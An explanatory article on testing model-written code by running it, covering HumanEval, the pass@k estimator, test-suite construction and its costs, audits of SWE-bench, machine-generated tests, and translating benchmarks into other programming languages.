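# Testing model-written code by running it: the cost of test suites, safe isolation, and evaluation without execution

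## How generated code is tested by running it

Code generation means producing a computer program from a description of what the program should do. A program written by a large language model can read well and still give wrong answers, so evaluators usually run it on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected results. A program is *functionally correct* if it does what its task asks, however it is written. The checks together form a *test suite*. Each check pairs an input with an expected result, and a program counts as correct only if it passes every check.

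Programmers tested their own code by running it long before language models existed. The practice became common for scoring models after OpenAI published HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, in 2021. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to measure Codex, a language model they had trained further on public code. Descendants of Codex powered the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot.

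### One evaluation, step by step

The first problem in HumanEval is to write a function named `has_close_elements`. EvalScope's *HumanEval* page, part of the evaluation toolkit's documentation, reproduces the problem. The model receives the function's name, its two inputs (a list of numbers and a threshold) and a short English description (a docstring). The function must return True if any two numbers in the list are closer together than the threshold. Two examples follow. The list 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 with threshold 0.5 gives False, and 1.0, 2.8, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 2.0 with threshold 0.3 gives True, because 2.8 and 3.0 are 0.2 apart.

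The model's job is to write the body of the function. Suppose it produces this:

```
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return any(abs(b - a) < threshold
               for a, b in zip(ordered, ordered[1:]))
```

The code sorts the numbers and checks whether any number is too close to the next one. A *harness* is the software that joins generated code to the tests, runs them and records the result. It combines the original prompt, the model's code and the test suite, adds a line that calls the tests on `has_close_elements`, and runs everything as one program in a separate process with a time limit (four seconds by default in EvalScope). Each test is an assertion, a line that raises an error unless its condition holds. One assertion checks that the function returns True for the list 1.0, 2.0, 3.9, 4.0, 5.0, 2.2 with threshold 0.3, and another checks that it returns False for the same list with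 threshold 0.05. The code above passes in OpenAI's *human-eval*, the harness released with the problems, which records "passed" if the program reaches its end, "failed" if anything raises an error, and "timed out" if the program exceeds the time limit.

Without `sorted`, the otherwise unchanged function compares each number only with its neighbour in the order given. It still passes both docstring examples and both tests just described. But the suite also contains the list 1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 2.0 with threshold 0.1. The two 2.0s are four places apart, so the altered function returns False where the test expects True, and the verdict is "failed".

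Without such a test, the harness would have accepted a wrong program, which is a *false pass*. In a *false fail*, the harness rejects a correct program, and the cause may have nothing to do with the tests. In the evaluations for *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), several models wrote HumanEval programs that were correct except for stray Unicode characters. Python rejected these characters as syntax errors until the evaluators added a step to remove them. OpenAI also warns that correct programs may fail when the machine runs short of memory.

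(The word "harness" has a second use. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the evaluation harness, which is the sense here, from the agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps.)

### HumanEval

HumanEval contains 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Each problem has a prompt, a test function, the name of the function to call and a *reference solution*, a program known or believed to be correct. The problems are roughly as hard as easy job-interview questions. With one attempt at each problem, a 12-billion-parameter version of Codex solved 28.8% of them, and GPT-J, an openly available model of the time, solved 11.4%. GPT-3, the general-purpose model on which OpenAI had built Codex, solved none.

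OpenAI's staff wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large share of GitHub, the site where programmers publish code, and GitHub already contained answers to most existing exercises. Chen and colleagues note that more than ten public repositories contained solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site that supplied part of another recent benchmark. A model could have scored well on those problems by recalling the solutions. Writing new problems gave only temporary protection, because OpenAI published HumanEval on GitHub too, and it acknowledges in its description of the dataset that later training data will probably include the problems.

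The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. Leading models score 95% or more by consensus estimates, and *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the remaining error to noise in the dataset. The benchmark is still the easiest example of how the method works, and much of the later literature uses its format.

### Why evaluators stopped comparing text

Before Codex, researchers mostly scored generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution. The usual measure was BLEU, which came from machine translation and counts the short sequences of words that two texts share. BLEU needs only one reference per problem and doesn't require running the code.

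This problem arises even with `has_close_elements`, whose reference solution uses two nested loops to compare every pair of positions in the list. The sorting version above is also correct but shares little text with the reference. Deleting `sorted` from it makes the program wrong but barely changes the overlap. Text measures score a program by its similarity to one correct solution, which is a poor guide to correctness when many different solutions are correct.

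The same is true of real samples. Chen and colleagues print eight Codex attempts at a function that decides whether a number is prime. Three are correct but have little in common: one tries every smaller divisor and keeps a flag, one tries only odd divisors up to the square root, and one steps through candidates in sixes. Of the five wrong attempts, four are sensible divisor searches that fail only on the input 1, which they call prime, and the fifth is an unfilled placeholder.

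"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" computed BLEU for all of its 12-billion-parameter model's HumanEval samples against the reference solutions, then compared the scores of right and wrong programs for each problem. The two distributions overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often outscored right ones, so a rise in BLEU need not mean that a model writes more working code. This evidence comes from one model on short Python functions, but the underlying reason, that programs with different text can behave the same way, applies to any programming language.

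### pass@k

A model's output is partly random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The standard score, *pass@k*, is therefore the probability that at least one of k programs sampled from the model passes all the tests, averaged over the problems in the benchmark.

If a single sample passes with probability p, then pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p, so the evaluator draws n samples, counts the c that pass, and estimates. The obvious move is to put c/n in place of p. Chen and colleagues use a different formula:

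pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator counts all groups of k samples that can be picked from the n, and the numerator counts the groups made up entirely of failures. The fraction is the share of groups with no working sample.

Suppose a model generates n = 10 samples for a problem, c = 3 of them pass the tests, and we want to estimate the probability that at least one of k = 5 samples passes. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten samples, and 21 of those groups contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. The obvious formula, which uses the observed failure rate of 0.7 for each of the five samples, gives 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832.

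This one case doesn't show which number is better. If p is 0.3, the true pass@5 is 0.832, which is exactly what the obvious formula gives, but only because c happened to be 3. Another run of ten samples might produce one success, where the obvious formula gives 0.410 and the other gives 0.500, or two, where they give 0.672 and 0.778. On average over runs of ten samples with p = 0.3, the obvious formula gives about 0.760, well below the true value, while the other gives exactly 0.832.

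The shortfall arises because the obvious formula treats the k programs as draws from the pool of n with replacement, so the same failed program can appear more than once in a group. A group of k different samples consists of k independent attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The formula from the Codex paper averages over all such groups, so its expected value is right. The sum over the possible numbers of successes i simplifies to (1 − p)^k because C(n−i, k) · C(n, i) / C(n, k) equals C(n−k, i).

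The bias shrinks as the number of samples, n, grows, so an evaluator who draws more samples would report a better score for the same model. This can distort comparisons between models. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remained even when n was more than five times k. They drew 200 samples per problem for values of k up to 100. When there are fewer samples than k, no unbiased estimate exists, and OpenAI's script leaves the score out.

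Pass@k has to be estimated for each problem and then averaged. It can't be extrapolated from a benchmark's overall pass@1, because problems differ greatly in difficulty. On three HumanEval problems printed in the Codex paper, the chance that one sample passes is 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. If all the problems had been equally hard for Codex, its 28.8% pass@1 would have meant solving about 97% of them within ten attempts. The measured pass@10 was 46.8%.

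A high pass@k is also weak evidence of dependability. A better measure is pass^k, the probability that *all* k attempts succeed. A system that succeeds three times in four succeeds three times in a row about 42% of the time. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 507 office tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, twenty times each. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, had a pass@20 of 89.35% and a pass^20 of 10.93%.

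### What running the code requires

Running generated code is quick once the setup is done. OpenAI's harness runs 32,800 programs, 200 for each HumanEval problem, in about 16 minutes. Most of the work is in the setup, which takes more effort than HumanEval suggests.

Somebody has to write the tests. HumanEval has about 1,260, for functions whose correct outputs a person can work out on paper. Larger programs need more tests, and their correct outputs are harder to establish.

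The code also needs an environment with the correct language version, libraries and files. A standard Python installation is enough for HumanEval. Chen and colleagues had more difficulty when they collected extra training problems by recording function calls inside open-source projects. They kept about 40,000 of the millions of candidate functions, partly because most of the recorded objects were unusable unless the project they came from was installed.

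Model-written code is *untrusted code*, meaning that nobody has checked its effects before it runs. It may delete files or open network connections, by accident or otherwise, so evaluators run it in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what running code can read, change and reach. OpenAI built a sandbox for the Codex experiments and released its public harness with the line that executes the generated code disabled, so that users would have to read a warning before enabling it.

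These burdens have led to interest in methods that avoid some or all of them. *Execution-free evaluation* judges a program without running it, so it needs no environment or sandbox. *Test-free evaluation* judges a program without a test suite, so nobody has to write one. BLEU is both execution-free and test-free, as are most of its successors, including metrics that a neural network learns from examples and *LLM judges*, which are language models asked to decide whether a program is correct.

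An evaluation method can avoid running code and still need a test suite, or run code without one. For example, a language model can read a program and its test suite and predict whether the tests would pass. This avoids execution, but someone still has to write the tests. An evaluator can also run a generated program and a reference solution on the same random inputs and look for differences. This requires a working environment and a sandbox, but no prepared suite of expected results.

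The Codex experiments gave an early measure of how much doing without tests and execution can reduce the share of problems solved. A version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample per problem. When Chen and colleagues generated 100 samples per problem and used the tests to pick one, it solved 77.5%. When they instead picked the sample to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token (a token is a word or fragment of one), without running any code, it solved 44.5%.

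## Writing tests that catch wrong code, and what they cost

A test suite should accept every correct program, including those that work in ways the suite's author never thought of, and reject every incorrect one. Building a suite takes five steps: stating the task precisely, writing a reference solution, choosing inputs, setting the expected output for each input, and running the tests on both correct and incorrect programs.

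### From a task to a test suite

The task statement has to specify every behaviour that the tests check. This is easy for `has_close_elements`, because the words "closer than" make clear that two numbers exactly the threshold apart don't count. Real bug reports leave much more unspecified. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, gives the model such a report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code at the time. The tests come from the change that the project's developers made to resolve the report. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the model has fixed the problem, and others pass beforehand and should still pass afterwards.

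For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of these tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, for a total of about 5,100 reviews. Every reviewer first had to pass a qualifying test, for which OpenAI's engineers had labelled 50 tasks themselves. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. A serious objection from any one reviewer was enough to drop a task. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the remaining 540 or so became SWE-bench Verified. The screening only identified tasks whose existing tests looked fair, and it produced no new tests.

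The reference solution usually supplies the expected outputs, so a mistake in it becomes a mistake in the tests. Even code from a respected project can contain such mistakes. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, uses tasks that maintainers of open-source projects built from their own code. Reviewers looked for errors in the solutions the projects had adopted, and in 80% of the tasks the final reference solution differs from the adopted one. One automated review found a security vulnerability in a project's published code.

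Inputs should include ordinary cases and *edge cases*, unusual but valid inputs that tend to break programs, such as an empty list, repeated values, or the largest number the task allows. The author can work out each expected output by hand for a small function, but for a larger program it's easier to run the reference solution and record the result. Some tasks have several right answers, such as finding a shortest route when several are equally short. Recording only one of them would cause false fails, so the author has to write a *checker*, a small program that decides whether a given answer is acceptable.

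The last step, trying out the tests, can take longest. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a demanding routine from the benchmark's first version. Each task's author acts as a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to get an incomplete solution past the grading, which exposes false passes. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, and if it fails, the grading is too rigid. Four more solutions of varying quality show whether the scores separate good work from bad. Reviewers then examine the task and often send it back. In total, the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours for the 150 tasks in that version, which is about three years of full-time work for one person.

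### What thin tests let through

HumanEval tests each function on a handful of inputs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) measured how much wrong code those tests missed.

One HumanEval problem is to write a function, `common`, that returns the elements two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's answer went wrong in its last line. In condensed form, it did this:

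```
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(x for x in l1 if x in l2)
    return list(set(shared))
```

The function sorts the shared elements and then converts them to a set to remove duplicates. A Python set doesn't preserve order, so the sorting may be lost. The inputs in the first three rows below come from HumanEval, and Liu and colleagues added the one in the fourth.

| First list | Second list | Expected | Returned | Verdict |
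|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | (empty) | (empty) | (empty) | pass |
| 5, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | pass |
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | pass |
| 6, 8, 1 | 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 | fail |

The standard Python interpreter stores a small set in eight slots and normally picks the slot for a whole number by its remainder after division by eight. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 happen to come out in increasing order, but 8 has remainder 0, so it comes out ahead of 1 and 6. Removing duplicates before sorting would have fixed the function.

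Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to find such inputs automatically. It first gave ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing inputs, and ChatGPT proposed about 30 new inputs per problem. EvalPlus then altered these at random according to their type. It added 1 to a number or subtracted 1, deleted or repeated an item in a list, or cut a piece out of a string. With a limit of one hour per problem, this produced about 1,000 more inputs, and the reference solution supplied the expected outputs.

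Some altered inputs make no sense for the task, such as a negative number where the function needs a count. A correct program may do anything with them, so it could wrongly fail the test. Liu and colleagues hand-wrote rules for valid inputs for 83 of the 164 problems, and EvalPlus discarded inputs that broke the rules. By their count, the average number of tests per problem rose about 80-fold, from 9.6 to 764.1.

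Nearly every model's score fell on the larger suite. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4 went from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT from 73.2% to 63.4%. The ranking also changed. Two open models of the time, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, had scored 73.2% and 71.3% on the original tests, no better than ChatGPT, but they scored 64.6% and 67.1% on the larger suite, both higher than ChatGPT. Using too few tests can therefore mislead evaluators about which of two models is better.

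The reference solutions had faults of their own. Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 and compared the new versions with the originals. They found 18 defects, affecting 11% of the problems. Ten solutions had wrong logic, five failed on edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One of the ten is supposed to decide whether a date is valid. Its rule for the 30-day months comes down to this condition:

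```
month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the check for a day above 30 applies to every month, and the function rejects 31 December. None of HumanEval's tests exposed the error. An evaluator who had generated new tests from that solution would have marked correct programs wrong.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Adding tests reduces false passes, but each added test also raises the chance of a false fail, because a program has to pass all of them. The SWE-bench tests were especially prone to false fails because they were written to check one particular change, by developers who could see that change. The benchmark applies them to solutions from models that have seen only the bug report.

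The 2024 screening left many of these faults in place. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, those that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every issue they raised. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

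In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow, requiring details that a correct solution need not share. In one task, the report describes a feature missing from the diagrams drawn by pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests begin by importing a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the original developers chose and the report doesn't mention. A solution that adds the feature but names the function anything else fails before any check runs.

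In 18.8% of the tasks, the tests were too wide, meaning they checked behaviour the description left out. For example, one task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single missing result from the function `nthroot_mod`. The original change resolved three reports about that function, and the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed on the other two. The remaining 5.1% of the tasks had assorted faults.

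The audit covered tasks that a strong model tended to fail, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Even if every other task were sound, about 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) would be faulty. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so these faults could explain much of the gap to 100%.

Narrow tests also favor models that have seen the original fix in training, since they may already know the names the tests require. The leading models that OpenAI examined could all reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests depended on a new parameter called `edit_only`, and in its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which Django version introduced it.

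OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, instead. It then audited SWE-bench Pro too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task, for a total of 1,430 reviews. They judged 249 tasks (34.1% of the public set) to be broken. In a parallel review, AI agents investigated the same tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 (27.4%) to be broken.

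Some of the SWE-bench Pro tests were too strict, and others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, more than twice the share that the agents found. The best models had meanwhile scored 80.3%, which is higher than the share of tasks judged sound in either review, so some of those passes must have come on broken tasks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

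### Generating tests by machine

Reviews on this scale are practical for a few hundred tasks, but developers who train models with test results as the reward need suites for tens of thousands of problems. For *Klear-CodeTest*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated tests for 27,965 programming-contest problems, averaging 86 per problem, and built their own sandbox to run them. Contest problems suit this purpose because their statements are precise and correct solutions are easy to collect. Fu and colleagues kept only problems with at least two reference solutions.

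For each problem, a language model reads the statement and a reference solution and writes two generator programs, one for 80 ordinary inputs and one for 20 edge cases. The instructions call for inputs that would make a naive algorithm exceed the time limit. The system runs both reference solutions on every input, within the problem's time and memory limits. If the outputs match, the input and output become a test. If they differ, or if a program crashes or runs too long, the system returns the error to the model, which revises its generator. Two rounds of revision were enough for around 80% of the problems, and Fu and colleagues stopped after three.

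Requiring the two reference solutions to give the same output removes inputs that a format check would let through, and Fu and colleagues found such inputs. The method can't detect a mistake that both solutions share. It also discards good inputs when a problem has several right answers, as about a quarter of Codeforces problems do. For these problems, the language model writes a checker, then reviews and repairs it. In a trial on 700 such problems, the repair raised the number of working checkers from 334 to 426, which left about 40% of the problems without one.

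Fu and colleagues measured the quality of the tests by running them on programs from three language models. They report that the tests correctly classified 91.4% of the right programs and 87.8% of the wrong ones. The contest sites' public tests caught only 47.2% of the wrong ones. However, a program counted as right if it passed the public tests, an older generated set and the new tests. Wrong programs that passed all three therefore counted as right, so the real catch rate is probably below 87.8%. The 91.4% is hard to interpret, because by this definition no right program could have failed the new tests.

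A 4-billion-parameter model scored 54.1% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. Training with the new tests as the reward raised its score to 59.1%, compared with 57.3% after the same training with an existing collection of tests.

Most software has no second reference solution and no precise statement. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses the finished program as the specification. It gives a model a working program, such as the database SQLite or the video tool FFmpeg, with its documentation but without its source code. The model must write a new program that behaves the same way. The original program's behaviour on each input is the expected result, so nobody has to work it out. The tests check only effects that a user could observe, such as printed text, exit codes and files, which rules out the `get_annotation` fault. The model can also run the original,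 so it can in principle discover any behaviour that the tests check.

An AI agent writes these tests. It reads the program's source code, documentation and existing tests, runs the program on varied inputs, and turns the results into assertions. It also measures *line coverage*, the share of the program's lines that the tests execute, and writes more tests for the lines they miss. The agent wrote an average of 27.8 tests per task when given a single request for a full suite, and 51.7 when given six specialised requests. With the coverage loop, the median was about 750. Yang and colleagues ran the tests several times on the original program and discarded any that didn't pass every time.

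Across 100 projects, the generated suites executed 79.7% of the lines on average, and the projects' own suites executed 56.8%. But on 12 projects that Yang and colleagues picked for having a dedicated suite that tests the whole program thoroughly, the generated suites averaged 62.16% and the projects' own suites 66.11%. About a fifth of ProgramBench's tests came from the projects themselves, so the generated suites were not fully independent.

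### What line coverage does not prove

A test can execute a line without checking what the line does. The faulty `common` function has two lines in its body, and any input runs both. The three passing tests in the table therefore reach 100% line coverage and still miss the error.

Liu and colleagues measured this gap when they tried to shrink their enlarged HumanEval suite. For each problem, they looked for a small set of tests that covered every branch the full suite covered, where a branch is one possible outcome of a decision in the code. GPT-4 scored 88.4% on the original tests, 86.0% on the reduced suite and 76.2% on the full suite. The reduced suite therefore caught only about a fifth of the additional failures that the full suite found beyond the original tests.

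*Mutation testing* is a stricter standard. The evaluator makes many copies of the reference solution, each with one small deliberate error, and counts how many fail at least one test. For instance, a copy of `has_close_elements` might use `<=` in place of `<`. To expose that error, a test needs a list in which the closest two numbers are exactly the threshold apart. When Liu and colleagues chose tests by this standard, GPT-4's score fell to 82.9%. Choosing tests that had caught wrong programs from other models lowered it further, to 78.7%, with an average of only 13.8 tests per problem. Real mistakes were a better guide for choosing tests than artificial ones, but this method requires a collection of existing wrong programs.

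Yang and colleagues found many tests that ran code and checked almost nothing. One called a program with its `--help` option and checked only that it exited without an error. Another accepted either of two different outputs. They ran the tests on a dummy program that does nothing useful, and it passed an average of 18.5% of each task's tests. They then wrote rules that flag weak checks automatically and had the agent revise the flagged tests. The dummy's pass rate fell to 3.7%, and they deleted the tests it still passed. Four leading models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the stricter tests, and their ranking stayed the same.

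Even strong checks cover only a finite number of inputs and the properties that somebody chose to check. ProgramBench, for example, doesn't measure speed or memory use, so a rebuilt program could pass every test while running far more slowly than the original.

### Qualities that tests leave out

A change to a real project can pass every test and still be unwelcome to the project's maintainers. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, even after it allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers who maintain scikit-learn,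 Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not revise their work after comments, so the result may understate what they could do with feedback.

FrontierCode is designed to grade what such a maintainer looks for. Its harness runs tests and checks whether a change stays within the files and size the task calls for and follows the project's formatting rules. It also runs the model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the problem. A language model judges readability and design against written criteria. Another adapts the reference tests to the names in the submitted solution, which avoids false fails of the pylint kind but makes the verdict depend partly on a model. The maintainers mark some criteria as blocking, and a solution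 that misses any of these scores zero. Lu and colleagues report a false-pass rate 81% below that of SWE-bench Pro.

One task from the first version shows why behaviour alone isn't enough to judge a solution. The model has to add a function, `LOG_WARNING`, to a C++ project and use it for every warning message. For multi-line messages, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the error output. The printed text is identical either way. The maintainer's criteria still blocked the solution, because a later change to `LOG_WARNING` would affect the first line of each message but not the others.

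The October 2026 version has 43% more blocking criteria. When it came out, the highest score was 45.5%, from Claude Opus 5.5, which had scored 54.6% on the previous version. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if a prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, a solution should fix both. This is close to the fault OpenAI's reviewers found in the SymPy task, where the tests checked problems that the description left out. Cognition includes such a requirement only if a developer could be expected to infer it from the instructions and the existing code, which the maintainers have to judge separately for every task.

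## Carrying a test suite into another programming language

HumanEval's tests are written in Python. Each one calls a Python function on Python values and compares the result with another Python value, so the tests can't check a Rust or Java solution, even though most of the tasks make sense in any language. To measure how well a model writes Rust, an evaluator has to rebuild every part of the benchmark that depends on the language.

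Some of those parts go into the prompt. The model needs a function signature in the new language, which gives the function's name, its inputs and, in many languages, the types of the inputs and result. The task description has to be reworded, because a Python "list" is an "array" in JavaScript and a "vector" in Rust. Other parts are used to judge the code. Every input and expected result has to be translated into the new language, and the test has to compare values in a way that suits that language. The harness needs a compiler or interpreter, a script that runs it, and a rule for where to cut off the model's output.

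The body of the function needs no translation, because the model writes it. The Amazon paper *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* explains that the reference solution can also stay in Python, because the model's code replaces it when the tests run.

### One problem in Python and in Rust

Problem 136 in HumanEval is to write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns a pair, the largest negative number and the smallest positive one. If the list has no negative number, or no positive one, the function returns `None` in that position. One of the tests is:

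```
assert largest_smallest_integers([2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]) == (None, 1)
```

The Rust version needs a signature with types, and the test changes with it:

```
fn largest_smallest_integers(lst: Vec<isize>)
    -> (Option<isize>, Option<isize>)

assert_eq!(largest_smallest_integers(vec![2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]),
           (None, Some(1)));
```

Here `isize` is a type of whole number, and `vec!` builds Rust's nearest equivalent of a Python list. The expected 1 has become `Some(1)` because Rust fixes types in advance, whereas a Python variable can hold either a number or `None`. In Rust, a whole number that may be missing has the type `Option<isize>`, whose values are `None` and numbers wrapped in `Some`. If the test still expected `(None, 1)`, it wouldn't compile, and every Rust solution would fail, even the correct ones.

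Translating a problem into another language can change how hard it is. In one Python attempt, Codex collected the negative and positive numbers in two lists, replaced an empty list with `None`, and then tried to take the maximum of `None`, which raises an error. A Rust compiler would reject that replacement before any test ran. Rust's function for finding the largest item also returns `None` when there are no items, so the obvious Rust solution handles an empty list without extra code. A model could therefore score better on this problem in Rust than in Python.

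### Rewriting the suite by hand

The most direct method is to have people rewrite every problem. In *CodeGeeX*, Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2023) rewrote the prompt, reference solution and tests of all 164 HumanEval problems in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go. This produced 656 new versions, and they called the result HumanEval-X.

People can adapt a problem where a literal translation would be unfair. Zheng and colleagues followed each language's naming conventions and put the descriptions where its programmers expect them. They also changed some expected results. Python's `bin` function turns 5 into `0b101`, while the Java equivalent gives `101`, so the Java tests leave out the prefix. Python rounds 2.5 to 2 because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, while most other languages round it to 3. Zheng and colleagues matched the tests to each language's own rounding. These changes keep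 the tests from failing correct code written in a language's natural style, but the five versions of a problem don't always test the same behaviour.

Each version comes with a reference solution in its own language, so an evaluator can check the translated tests for mistakes by running them on a correct program. The evaluator can also use the solutions to test how well a model translates a working program from one language to another.

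The compiler also affects test results. When Zheng and colleagues sorted the failures of four models, wrong answers were the most common kind in every language except Go. Go's compiler rejects any program with an unused variable or import, and they suspect that this rule stopped many programs with correct logic. These failures are accurate, since the programs don't run, but they are little evidence of whether the model could solve the problem.

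Each further language would mean another 164 rewrites by somebody fluent in it, and hand translation brings slips of its own.

### Translating it with small programs

*MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) translates HumanEval and MBPP, a larger set of short Python exercises, using one small program for each of 18 languages. Each program is far simpler than a full compiler because it handles only signatures, test values and descriptions.

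Before translating the benchmarks, Cassano and colleagues dropped three HumanEval problems whose prompts contain Python helper functions and replaced random tests with fixed ones in two others. They also added type annotations to the few HumanEval problems that lacked them. MBPP has no annotations, so they inferred its types from the values in its tests.

The translator then converts each signature and test value, using the value's type to decide how to write it. In problem 136, the result is a pair of optional whole numbers, so the translator converts each item separately, writing `None` for the first and `Some(1)` for the second. The input is a plain list of whole numbers, so the 1 inside it stays unwrapped.

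Some Python types have no good counterpart in some languages. Five HumanEval problems use types such as `Any`, an annotation that permits every kind of value. Cassano and colleagues leave these problems out for languages such as C++ and Rust. Their list of type translations includes `std::any` for C++, but C++ can't compare two such values with `==`, so a test couldn't check a result of that type. The Swift translator uses `AnyHashable`, which allows comparison.

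Translating tests into R, a language for statistics, raises no problems with types, but R has two kinds of list. Programmers mostly use vectors, which can't contain other vectors and whose items must all have the same type. Writing the nested list `[[1, 2], [3]]` with R's vector function `c` flattens it to 1, 2, 3. The translator therefore uses a vector when all the items have the same simple type, and R's more general list otherwise.

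The translator also has to change the equality check. Python's `==` compares two lists item by item, which is called deep equality. In JavaScript, `[2, 3] === [2, 3]` is false because the two arrays are separate objects. A literal translation would fail every solution that returns an array, so the translator imports a deep-equality function from a testing library.

The description changes as well. Perl has no True and False, so "return True" becomes "return 1", and "return False" becomes "return an empty string". In trials with Codex, translating such terms had a small but statistically reliable effect. Other choices mattered more. Perl functions have no named inputs, and Codex's score fell by 8 percentage points when Cassano and colleagues removed the lines that named them. Changing the comment style raised the score for Racket by 1.9 points and lowered it for PHP by 3.1. Codex scored only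 2.3 points higher in JavaScript than in Python, and that difference wasn't statistically significant. A gap of a few points between two languages can easily come from how somebody wrote the prompt.

Finally, the harness needs a rule for ending the model's output, because models of that time just continued the text they were given. Given only the first line of a function called `mean`, one of them wrote that function and then variance, standard deviation and several more. The harness cuts the output at a marker that usually follows a finished function, such as a new line starting with `def` in Python. For Ruby, Perl and D, the markers include a blank line, so a correct solution with a blank line in the middle would be cut off there and fail.

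The table lists the 18 translators by length, with one adjustment that each makes. The line counts are for 2022.

| Language | Lines | Declared types | One adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket | 38 | no | Single-quoted strings become double-quoted |
| Ruby | 41 | no | Lists and tuples both become arrays |
| Lua | 43 | no | Lists, tuples and dictionaries all become tables |
| JavaScript | 45 | no | Lists and tuples both become arrays |
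| Perl | 49 | no | False becomes an empty string |
| PHP | 50 | no | Lists, tuples and dictionaries all become arrays |
| R | 98 | no | Lists become vectors where possible |
| D | 117 | yes | Dictionaries need a wrapper, because they can't be empty |
| TypeScript | 117 | yes | Array types come from the Python annotations |
| Bash | 120 | no | Lists become text with spaces between the items |
| Julia | 125 | no | An empty list needs an explicit item type |
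| Rust | 147 | yes | Optional values need `Some` |
| C# | 149 | yes | `Any` becomes `object` |
| Scala | 152 | yes | A choice of two types becomes `Either` |
| Java | 153 | yes | Tuples need an outside library |
| Go | 210 | yes | Problems with optional types drop out |
| C++ | 244 | yes | Each choice of types needs a newly declared type |
| Swift | 479 | yes | The translator writes new type definitions into the prompt |

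The nine languages with declared types needed 196 lines of code on average, and the other nine needed 68. Each language also needs a run script of about 20 lines. The script compiles the program if necessary, runs it with a time limit and records whether it passed, failed a test or contained a syntax error.

That is very little work compared with 164 rewrites per language, and the same translator handles any further benchmark of the same kind. But nobody writes a reference solution in the new language, so the evaluator can't confirm that the translated tests accept a correct program until a model produces one. The translator also copies expected results literally. If a result depends on Python rounding 2.5 to 2, a Rust program that uses Rust's usual rounding, to 3, will fail. Zheng and colleagues corrected cases like this by hand.

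The latest extension of this method, HumanEval-X++, has 25 target languages. Yuki, Zeng and colleagues published it in August 2026 in *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision*. Given a working solution in one of six common languages, the model has to rewrite it in the target language without a description of the task. MultiPL-E's rules produce the tests, and the benchmark leaves out problems that the rules can't translate. A translation into Julia, for example, uses 158 of the 164 problems.

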